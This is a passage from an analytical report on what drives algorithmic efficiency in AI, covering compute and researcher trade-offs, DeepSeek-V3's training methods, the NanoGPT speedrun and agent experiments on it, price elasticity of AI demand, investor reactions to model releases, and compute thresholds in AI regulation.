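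These guesses rely on a formula with fixed weights, much like Ho and Whitfill's. The researcher compared the guesses with answers from a survey used for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025. The researcher reads the answers as implying that halving compute would slow progress by about 26 per cent, and halving the number of researchers working in parallel would slow it by about 20 per cent.

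Such judgements deserve less weight than measurements, since the people making them have worked almost entirely in a period of growing compute. They may know which experiments they would cancel first, but not what they would discover if the shortage lasted for years. Still, the survey answers conflict with both extremes. Halving compute would slow progress by 50 per cent if progress depended on compute alone, and not at all if compute had no effect.

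### A randomised trial

Ho and Whitfill proposed settling some of these questions by randomising compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that would also vary staff. In a simple design, some teams would keep their usual resources, while others would get twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The company would then measure how much each team's discoveries reduced the compute needed for training.

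The table shows what different theories predict, with an ordinary team's output set at 1. The predictions assume that doubling all of a team's inputs doubles its discoveries.

| How research works | Twice the staff | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute are perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff and compute are perfect substitutes, with equal weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
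| Only staff matter | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only compute matters | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress comes from outside the team | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If compute and researchers are perfect complements, a trial that only added compute would show no gain, just as it would if compute had no effect on research. Including teams with twice the staff and twice the compute, and teams with less compute than usual, would help distinguish the two cases. Random assignment would also prevent managers from giving the most chips to the teams with the best ideas, a small-scale version of the selection bias in comparisons of published models.

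The trial would have limits. Teams in the same company talk to each other, so those with little compute could benefit from experiments run by those with more. A few months might be long enough to find small refinements but not an advance as large as the Transformer. The company would also have to test each discovery at several scales.

Cost is the main obstacle, because the company would have to give some teams fewer resources than its managers think best. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making a trial cheaper by replacing human researchers with AI agents. A company could give copies of the same agent different amounts of experimental compute and repeat the test many times. The results would apply most directly to automated research, since agents may choose and interpret experiments differently from people.

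Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution. Their September 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies, which suggests that nobody had yet published one.

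## Developers with little compute

Without a randomised trial, the nearest substitute is a case where something other than research results limits a developer's compute. Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted the chips Chinese companies can buy. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, limits entrants to one small model and eight chips. Algorithms improved a great deal in both cases, but neither limit covered every kind of compute, and both groups could learn from developers who had far more compute.

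### How DeepSeek-V3 saved chip-hours

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. In the company's own tests, it beat other openly available models and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Josephson compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, which took about 30.84 million H100 hours, or 11 times as many.

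Most of this gap comes from a difference in the number of operations. The usual estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, the chips at both companies averaged about 340 trillion operations per second each.

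DeepSeek-V3 needs so few operations per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a router scores 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and only the eight with the highest scores process it, along with one shared expert that processes every token. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty to training to prevent this, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. It lowers the adjustment after a training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raises it after one in which the expert received too few.

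The company's other methods save different things.

| Method | What it saves | Fewer training operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Work on each token | Yes |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory for earlier text when the model runs | Hardly |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) | Time and memory per operation | No |
| DualPipe, a scheduling method | Time chips spend waiting for each other | No |

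Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about each earlier token into one short list of numbers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a memory saving of up to 93.3 per cent. This makes the finished model much cheaper to run but explains little of the 11-fold gap in training. Eight-bit arithmetic can roughly double a chip's peak speed, yet DeepSeek's chips only matched the average speed of Meta's, which used 16-bit numbers. The faster arithmetic probably made up for the slower links and for the extra communication that a mixture of experts needs.

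Using fewer operations is an efficiency gain only if the model performs as well. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that a mixture of experts as carefully built as DeepSeek's has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3. If so, and if DeepSeek's model and Llama 3.1 are equally capable, the remaining factor of nearly 4 must have other sources, such as better data. Part of it may also reflect the choice of Llama 3.1 as the comparison. Meta had decided to train it without a mixture of experts, so it is not a good measure of what a developer with plenty of chips could have achieved in 2024.

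### Did the shortage produce the methods?

DeepSeek's DualPipe is the best candidate for an innovation caused by export controls. The H800's main weakness is its links to other chips, and DualPipe lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so the exchange adds almost no time. DeepSeek also cut memory use enough to avoid tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model among chips that requires constant communication. Hicks would have expected this, since inventors were saving the input that had become scarce. But these methods don't reduce the number of operations needed, so they don't improve algorithmic efficiency.

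The case is weaker for mixture of experts, which produced the saving in operations. The experts sit on different chips, so the design needs more communication between chips, which the H800 limits. The idea was also old, and DeepSeek presents its version as a refinement of earlier designs, including GShard, which Google researchers published in 2021. Eight-bit training depended on chips that support it, as the H800 does. DeepSeek's report describes low cost as a standing aim of the company, which any developer that pays for its own chips might share. A shortage may have made DeepSeek try harder, but nobody has observed what the company would do with unlimited chips.

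DeepSeek's headline cost also leaves out most of the compute that matters for discovery, so a small final run is compatible with a large experimental budget. The $5.576 million figure, which alarmed investors in January 2025, covers training time at $2 per chip-hour. It excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". At the four developers described in the previous section, final runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of research and development compute. If DeepSeek was similar, it used between 12 and 28 million chip-hours in total, which would have kept its cluster of 2,048 H800s busy for 8 to 19 months.

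Distillation also accounts for some of DeepSeek-V3's performance. After the main training, DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models to teach V3 to reason better. This final stage took only 5,000 chip-hours, which do not appear to include the compute used to train the R1 model. Text from other companies' models may also have entered the training data, since it is common on the web. If it did, compute used in the United States helped make a Chinese model more efficient.

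Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, so restricting chips should slow the discovery of more like them. Critics of export controls might draw the opposite lesson from the company's success. Josephson's team did not test a mixture of experts, but the larger studies described earlier support his view that the gain from one grows with compute. His claim about discovery has less support, because DeepSeek had tried both its expert design and its attention method in an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, and the company's report compares ways of balancing experts in a model with 16 billion parameters. DeepSeek was also short of compute only compared with its richest rivals. The final training run used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the original Transformer paper.

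### What a short lag can show

The gap between developers with little compute and the leaders varies by skill. DeepSeek-V3 did worse than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English but better on those in Chinese. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 followed in December, so a crude estimate of DeepSeek's lag at that time is seven months.

Judging a follower's algorithms by its lag requires knowing the gap in compute. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the example at the start of the report. If their algorithms are equally good, the follower will be ln 10 / ln 13.5 years behind, or about 11 months. If the follower is only seven months behind, its efficiency is about 2.2 times the leader's. The calculation doesn't show whether the follower invented better methods, chose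 better data or trained on the leader's outputs, and it ignores any time that the leader holds a finished model back.

Comparing efficiency before and after the export controls would come closer to a test if the comparison included developers the controls did not affect. Suppose efficiency grew 3-fold a year in both the United States and China before the controls of October 2022, then 4-fold a year in the United States and still 3-fold in China. An analyst looking only at China would find no effect, even though Chinese efficiency would be falling by a quarter each year relative to American efficiency.

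Several problems would make this comparison unreliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the first controls took effect, which changed spending and research in both countries. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it has no record from before the controls. American methods published after 2022 also helped Chinese developers, which would hide some of the harm from losing chips. The biggest problem is that estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise. Ranges for the whole field can be as wide as 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so a difference between 3-fold and 4-fold could not be detected.

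### A contest with a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun has a far better record of who improved what. Entrants compete to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using eight H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text. They publish their code, and each new record usually builds on the last. METR (2026) counts 77 records submitted by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

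A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5-fold a year, faster than most estimates for the whole industry, but the first entrants were catching up with methods already published. METR sorted the records by the origin of their ideas and found that imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones 3.0-fold and those invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Nearly all the early records used imported or adapted ideas, while a third of those since January 2025 used ideas invented in the contest.

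Progress after the catch-up was slower and less even. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by another 20 per cent. By the post's rough estimates, about two thirds of the seconds saved came from changes to the model or its training, and the rest came from engineering. From January 2025 to April 2026, training time on the same hardware fell by 57 per cent, so speed increased at a rate of roughly two times per year.

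The contest also helps explain the 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time from 2019 to 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues use to illustrate algorithmic efficiency. METR cites Parker Whitfill's matching estimate of 707-fold, which holds the hardware fixed, so it excludes gains from newer chips but includes gains from better use of the same chips, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach tries to count only the operations. The table compares these figures with the fall in cost calculated by Andrej Karpathy, as quoted by Willison (2026).

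| Measure of progress on GPT-2 | Gain since 2019 | Gain per year | Also includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, fixed hardware | 707x | 2.6x | Better use of chips |
| Training cost | 600x | 2.5x | Cheaper hardware, better data |
| Operations, same data | about 30x | 1.6x | Nothing else |
| Operations, with better data | about 300x | 2.2x | Better balance of model size and data |

Fewer operations on the same data thus account for only about 30-fold of the 707-fold gain. Whitfill's total leaves a factor of more than 20 for better use of chips, but Gundlach's own calculation puts it at about 2.5. Gundlach's figure relies on old prices and guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and he warns that these could be wrong by a factor of four.

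### Has progress at small scale been slow?

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the training experiments by Gundlach's team as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The contest's rate of 1.6-fold a year almost exactly matches the experiments' rate for models trained with 10^18 FLOP, but this is partly a coincidence because the two figures cover different years. The experiments span 2012 to 2023 and include the switch to the Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the period that overlaps with the history of GPT-2, they account for a 2.9-fold gain, while the contest's rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that his team missed some innovations and that some of the contest's tricks work only on its target.

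A slow rate might also reflect how little effort people have put in. METR (2026) estimated that all the work on the contest up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person, and would have cost about $250,000. The estimate comes from an AI model's reading of each entry, scaled up to match what two leading contributors remembered. The true figure is probably higher, because one of the two spent about 500 more hours thinking and talking about ideas, and the total leaves out all the research behind the imported methods. Even several times the estimated effort would be tiny compared with that of a single large AI company.

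METR also looked for signs that ideas were running out. Since January 2025, each 1 per cent gain in speed has taken around 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. The amount of work per gain showed no clear upward trend while the speed doubled. In Jones's equation, this means β is close to zero and constant research effort could sustain steady exponential progress. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that ideas were getting harder to find but that their tools and intuition had improved. Better AI assistants may also have helped, which would make β look lower than it is.

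Some methods from the contest have been used in much larger models. The third record introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, models thousands of times larger than the contest's. Gundlach found that the contest's combined improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly as much as one with 124 million, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects that some of them won't work at larger scales.

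### Agents with large budgets

People in the contest needed little compute to find these ideas. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 or 26 records between them, and each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR then tried the reverse, giving AI agents plenty of compute. It let six models work on the record from March 2026 with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each. Experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs. METR judges the results by what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

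The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that survived repeated testing. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5 and 1 per cent, with horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Their returns continued beyond a few thousand dollars but diminished, with each doubling of the budget bringing a roughly similar gain. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of the speedup and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400.

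Agents with larger budgets and newer models have done better on a related contest, which counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the method that adjusts the parameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. But the agents struggled to come up with new ideas.

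Prime Intellect later tested 18 models in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from a starting point of about 3,290 steps, inferred from the scores. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after another week, so about half of its gain came on the first day. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached 2,930. On this one research task, the best Chinese model roughly matched one leading American model and was well behind another. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods found this way would help in real training.

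These results suggest the value of experimental compute depends on who is using it. Each of METR's agents spent more on experiments than either contributor had spent on chips for all their records, yet found far less. The weaker agents gained nothing from the same hardware. A shortage of chips would matter little in a contest where good ideas are scarcer than chips, but it may matter more to a company with hundreds of able researchers.

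### Discovery while compute stands still

The contest is good evidence that people can keep finding better algorithms for years without larger training runs. Techniques invented in the contest improved speed by about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.4-fold including adapted ideas. Chinese developers' results are evidence that a company can come close to the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' training compute. Both findings contradict the strongest form of the input-driven reading, in which efficiency rises only when training runs grow.

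These cases don't show how fast the whole field would advance if everyone's compute stopped growing. Contestants borrowed FlexAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer, from a widely used software library, and took other methods from research papers. DeepSeek built on Google's designs. A developer that loses chips can still use ideas from elsewhere, but a worldwide freeze could reduce the supply of those ideas. As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese companies' budgets for experiments also kept growing under export controls.

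The contest also has a fixed target, so each improvement shortens the next experiment. A full trial took 45 minutes in 2024 and less than a minute and a half in 2026, so the same eight chips could run 31 times as many trials in the same time. Frontier developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to train larger models, so realistic trials still take a lot of compute. If their compute stopped growing and they also stopped enlarging their models, each improvement would reduce the compute their experiments need too, which might recover some of the progress lost when compute stopped growing.

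## Whether expected efficiency gains attract investment

The idea that expected efficiency gains attract investment is plausible partly because AI companies commit money to chips and data centres long before they earn anything from them. Some evidence on this comes from customers' purchases, companies' spending plans and share price movements.

*The Race to Efficiency* argued that diminishing returns would soon make progress unaffordable if efficiency stood still. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* gives a formula for the effective compute that a constant annual budget can buy, counting efficiency gains in hardware, software and algorithms. Eleven years of spending buy 11 times the first year's compute if efficiency never improves, and about 350 times if it doubles every 16 months. With the paper's scaling exponent of 0.063, the reducible part of the error falls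 by 14 per cent in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

An investor who expects these doublings therefore has more reason to keep funding larger models. The paper compares this with Moore's law, which gave chipmakers a shared expectation of steady improvement to plan their investments around. This expectation can be partly self-fulfilling, because the investment helps produce the improvement. But the formula holds the budget constant. It shows that a given budget achieves more as efficiency improves, so a company could also respond by spending less. The paper has no investment data to show which response is more common.

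### When a saving raises spending

Whether an efficiency gain raises or lowers spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. This is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, use is:

Q = k × p^(−ε)

Here Q is how much of a capability customers use, p is its price and k is the size of the market when the price is 1. Total spending is p × Q, or k × p^(1 − ε). If an efficiency gain cuts the price to a third, spending is multiplied by 3^(ε − 1).

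| Elasticity of demand | Use after the price falls to a third | Spending after the price falls to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.0 |

The last row matches the ideas world from the start of the report, where investors set compute at the square of efficiency. Efficiency attracts spending only if the elasticity exceeds 1. Growing use alone doesn't show this, because use rises at any elasticity above zero.

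The effect on compute also depends on why the price fell. If a better algorithm caused the cut, each task needs a third as many operations, so total compute changes by the same factor as spending. If sellers accepted lower profits, each task needs as many operations as before, so compute rises whenever use does. A price war can therefore increase demand for chips in a market where an efficiency gain would reduce it.

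Demand can also grow for other reasons, which would raise k. Suppose k doubles in a year while efficiency triples, and the elasticity is 0.5. Spending rises by 15 per cent, even though the efficiency gain on its own would have cut it by 42 per cent. Someone who saw only that efficiency and spending had both risen might conclude that the efficiency gain had attracted the extra spending.

### Barnett's argument

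Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who counted the compute behind past innovations) argued in an essay for Epoch AI that better algorithms would raise spending on AI compute, both in real terms and as a share of the economy. He disagreed with the many commentators who predicted in early 2025 that the efficiency of DeepSeek's models would reduce demand for AI chips.

Barnett gives two reasons. The first, which he calls the performance effect, is that a better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. The second, the substitution effect, is that cheaper AI services can replace other things businesses pay for, above all human labour. If AI is a good enough substitute, meaning the elasticity exceeds 1, businesses respond to lower prices by moving more of their total spending to AI.

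Barnett points to AI's own record, in which spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. This refutes the claim that spending must fall when efficiency rises. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because demand could have been growing for other reasons. Barnett doesn't rely on the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invoked in response to DeepSeek. He notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use.

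Barnett also describes how his prediction could fail. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6 per cent when he wrote, possibly because most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one. If AI stalls at the level of today's chatbots, the same could happen to spending on AI, and halving the compute a chatbot needs would mainly halve the amount spent on running it.

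Barnett's prediction also depends on the type of efficiency gain. Distillation mainly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it gives leading labs little reason to train larger models. He thinks DeepSeek's main innovations differ from distillation because they should still help at the largest scales.

At the other extreme, AI that could do all human work might attract as much spending as wages do now. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. The argument depends largely on this possibility. Investors who share Barnett's view are paying for what AI might become able to do, and efficiency gains attract them mainly because they bring those abilities closer.

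### What customers do when prices fall

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand directly, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many AI models. Several companies often sell the same openly available model at different prices, so the researchers could compare sales without differences between models affecting the result. In their preferred estimate, a 1 per cent lower price was associated with 1.11 per cent more use.

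At an elasticity of 1.11, cutting prices to a third would raise spending by only 13 per cent. The standard error of 0.22 implies a range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so spending could fall by 30 per cent or rise by about 80 per cent. The estimate of 1.11 is probably too high for the whole market. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers of the same model, which doesn't increase total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

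The long-run elasticity remains an open question, since firms take time to decide how to use AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the elasticity would have to be about 2.1 for these gains to explain all of the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs that Epoch AI measured. At 1.11, the gains would explain about a tenth of that growth, measured in logarithms. This comparison is rough, because the estimate covers the use of finished models and developers may respond differently when they plan training runs.

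Customers have also used lower prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model at GPT-4's level cost about a thousandth as much after two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady. The median score of the models customers used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a combined index of tests during 2025. Most customers still didn't buy the best models, which suggests that many tasks don't need them.

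Two model releases are consistent with the idea that lower prices attract demand that better performance alone doesn't. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model that was not at the frontier, appears to have increased total use. But this evidence covers only two releases on one marketplace, and something else may have affected use in the same weeks.

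Some customers keep the money they save. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the financial technology company Ramp, calls recent demand a "crack in the AI thesis" (Fortune, 2026). In Ramp's data, cheaper tokens had not led to a surge in demand for the best models.

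Citadel Securities describes a similar shift towards cheaper models, based on a falling index of the price and mix of tokens that customers buy. The index drops when prices fall or customers switch to cheaper models, so it can fall even while total spending grows. Citadel thinks lower prices could still increase demand for data centres by encouraging more use.

### Cheaper capability at a more expensive frontier

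*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a model through an entire test, which accounts for newer models often using more tokens per question. It found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

They then separated three causes of the price declines. Anyone can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. They therefore treated the extra decline among all models, compared with open models, as a sign of shrinking profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the rest. The table applies this method to their figures for science questions and competition mathematics.

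| Test | Total fall in price per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 3.2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Mock AIME | 11.7x | 3.3x | 1.4x | 2.5x |

Competition's share of the fall in prices is uncertain because open and closed models may also improve at different rates. For a set of programming tasks, prices fell by an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the 90 per cent interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so they may not have fallen at all.

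Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on each test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as the price of a given performance falls. If that price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for price roughly halved the yearly improvement among models that offered the best score for their cost. The same control made no difference among the record-holders, but there were only seven of them.

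The rising cost of frontier performance suggests that developers use efficiency gains to pursue higher scores as well as lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of one run of each test, not how many people pay for such performance, so their results don't show total spending.

Total spending is growing. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from four leading American developers lost market share over this period, but their use still grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga calls the growth in chip sales the Jevons paradox in practice. The data don't establish that efficiency caused this growth, because newer models use more tokens per task and demand for AI was already growing. They do show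 that any savings from efficiency were too small to reduce total demand.

Recent list prices are consistent with the research on prices. *There's not enough AI*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol cost 25 times as much. OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue as before. The post also cites Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said this would still leave the company short of capacity. A company that can't meet existing orders has a reason to build more capacity whether or not it expects algorithms to improve.

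### What came first

Investors may act before an expected gain arrives, but the order of events can still rule out some explanations. Statements from the time also show what companies said they expected.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet (2012) in less than a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. They wrote that faster chips and larger datasets should be enough to improve their results. Google bought their small company in 2013. Chips that another industry had already paid for made the advance possible, and the advance then attracted money to AI. AlexNet's large lead in an image-recognition contest attracted that money more than any saving in cost did.

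The Transformer better fits the view that expected efficiency gains attract investment. In 2017, its inventors at Google reported that it translated better than the best earlier models and took a small fraction of the compute to train. OpenAI adopted the design and announced in March 2019 that it would need to invest billions of dollars, including in large-scale computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws six months later, so the published paper can't explain Microsoft's decision, although OpenAI may already have shared similar results privately. Investors could also use the scaling laws to estimate how much a model would improve if they paid for more compute, but the laws didn't make any algorithm more efficient.

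The Information reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion data centre called Stargate. That September, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, and said that the model's performance improved with more compute both during training and while answering. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a plan, also called Stargate, to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Reasoning models may have strengthened the case for building, but planning had begun before o1 was released. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so they can raise spending even if the number of questions stays the same.

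DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. At $0.55 per million input tokens, it cost about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's o1-preview. Share prices mostly reacted a week later, after early figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. Between the market closes on 24 and 27 January, Nvidia fell 17 per cent, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Amazon rose 0.2 per cent and Meta 1.9 per cent. Since both buy large numbers of chips, this suggests that investors expected efficiency to reduce spending on compute. However, Microsoft and Alphabet, which are also large buyers, fell.

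The companies did not cut their spending plans after share prices fell. Meta kept to the plan it had announced on 24 January, to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for spending on infrastructure. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that when technology becomes cheaper, companies usually find more uses for it and spend more in total.

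These statements are only weak evidence that expected efficiency gains attract investment. Executives who had already committed to data centres had an interest in reassuring shareholders, and two weeks was too short to rework a budget in response to DeepSeek's results. The episode is better evidence against the view that an efficiency gain quickly makes companies stop building.

### Efficiency, capability and rivalry

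Taboga compares how share prices moved around the releases of R1 and a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, which helps to separate news about efficiency from news about competition. Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026. Like R1 at its release, K3 performed close to the frontier. But Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens, and running a standard set of tests on K3 cost only 29 per cent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

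| Share price or index | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost the most when the news was about cost. When a new competitor arrived at roughly the usual price, other Chinese developers selling similar models lost the most. This suggests that investors treat efficiency differently from capability and rivalry. But companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and during the second, chip shares also fell more widely and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore describes the changes without making a causal claim.

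Competition can also change prices and products without any new efficiency. In the days after R1's release, OpenAI cut its prices twice and released its o3-mini model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* describes o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had already announced the model in December 2024. The price cuts are a more plausible response. If they reduced OpenAI's profit per token, they would have increased use without reducing the compute per answer, and so raised demand for chips.

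*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) comes closer to a general test. It compares the returns of shares with high and low exposure to AI around 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusted for market-wide movements, the highly exposed shares returned about 1.1 percentage points more than the less exposed ones over the three days around a release. The difference was about 0.3 points around 36 releases from other developers.

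Investors therefore seem to value companies exposed to AI more highly when a leading developer releases a model. The study can't show that efficiency is the reason, because a release may bring better performance, lower prices and signs of future revenue at once. A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, but the company may not raise any, or may spend it on something other than compute.

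### How funding responds

Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody has credibly estimated how investors' funding responds to a gain in capability. In their economic loop, they assume that investment in compute grows one for one with output.

That assumption could be far from true for a single company, such as Moonshot AI. Taboga reports that after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot sought to list its shares at a value of about $30 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was $300 million. Investors who pay a hundred times revenue must care more about the future than about current sales. But they might expect cheaper training, more capable models, weaker competitors or all of these, and we can't tell which from the share price.

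To isolate the effect of efficiency on investment, researchers would need an efficiency gain that investors hadn't foreseen and that didn't make the best models more capable. They could then compare how much affected and unaffected AI companies raised afterwards, and on what terms. R1 came fairly close, but the clearest response was in a chip supplier's share price, and most leading AI developers had no publicly traded shares of their own.

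Researchers could separate the two effects by asking investors how much they would commit if today's best capability cost a third as much to produce, and how much if the cost stayed the same but the next model were more capable. No one seems to have published such a survey. The answers would still be predictions, which can be wrong. In January 2025, some investors expected DeepSeek to reduce demand for chips, but Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled over the following year.

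## Compute-based policy under each reading

Governments that want to regulate or slow AI have mostly turned to compute, because officials can count chips and arithmetic operations, unlike ideas. They have four main instruments. Reporting thresholds give developers of large models extra duties but don't limit what they train. Export controls restrict the chips available in certain countries, caps forbid training runs above a certain size, and pauses stop some or all development for a time. How much each one slows AI depends partly on whether compute produces algorithmic progress.

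### Reporting thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two best-known legal thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons says developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and may argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

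The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, enforcement of most of the Act began in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the training-compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations in September 2026.

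California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for reporting until his successor revoked the order. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but the governor vetoed it. A dollar threshold becomes outdated faster than a FLOP threshold. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, $100 million buys 91 times as much effective compute after three years, while a fixed number of FLOP provides 27 times as much.

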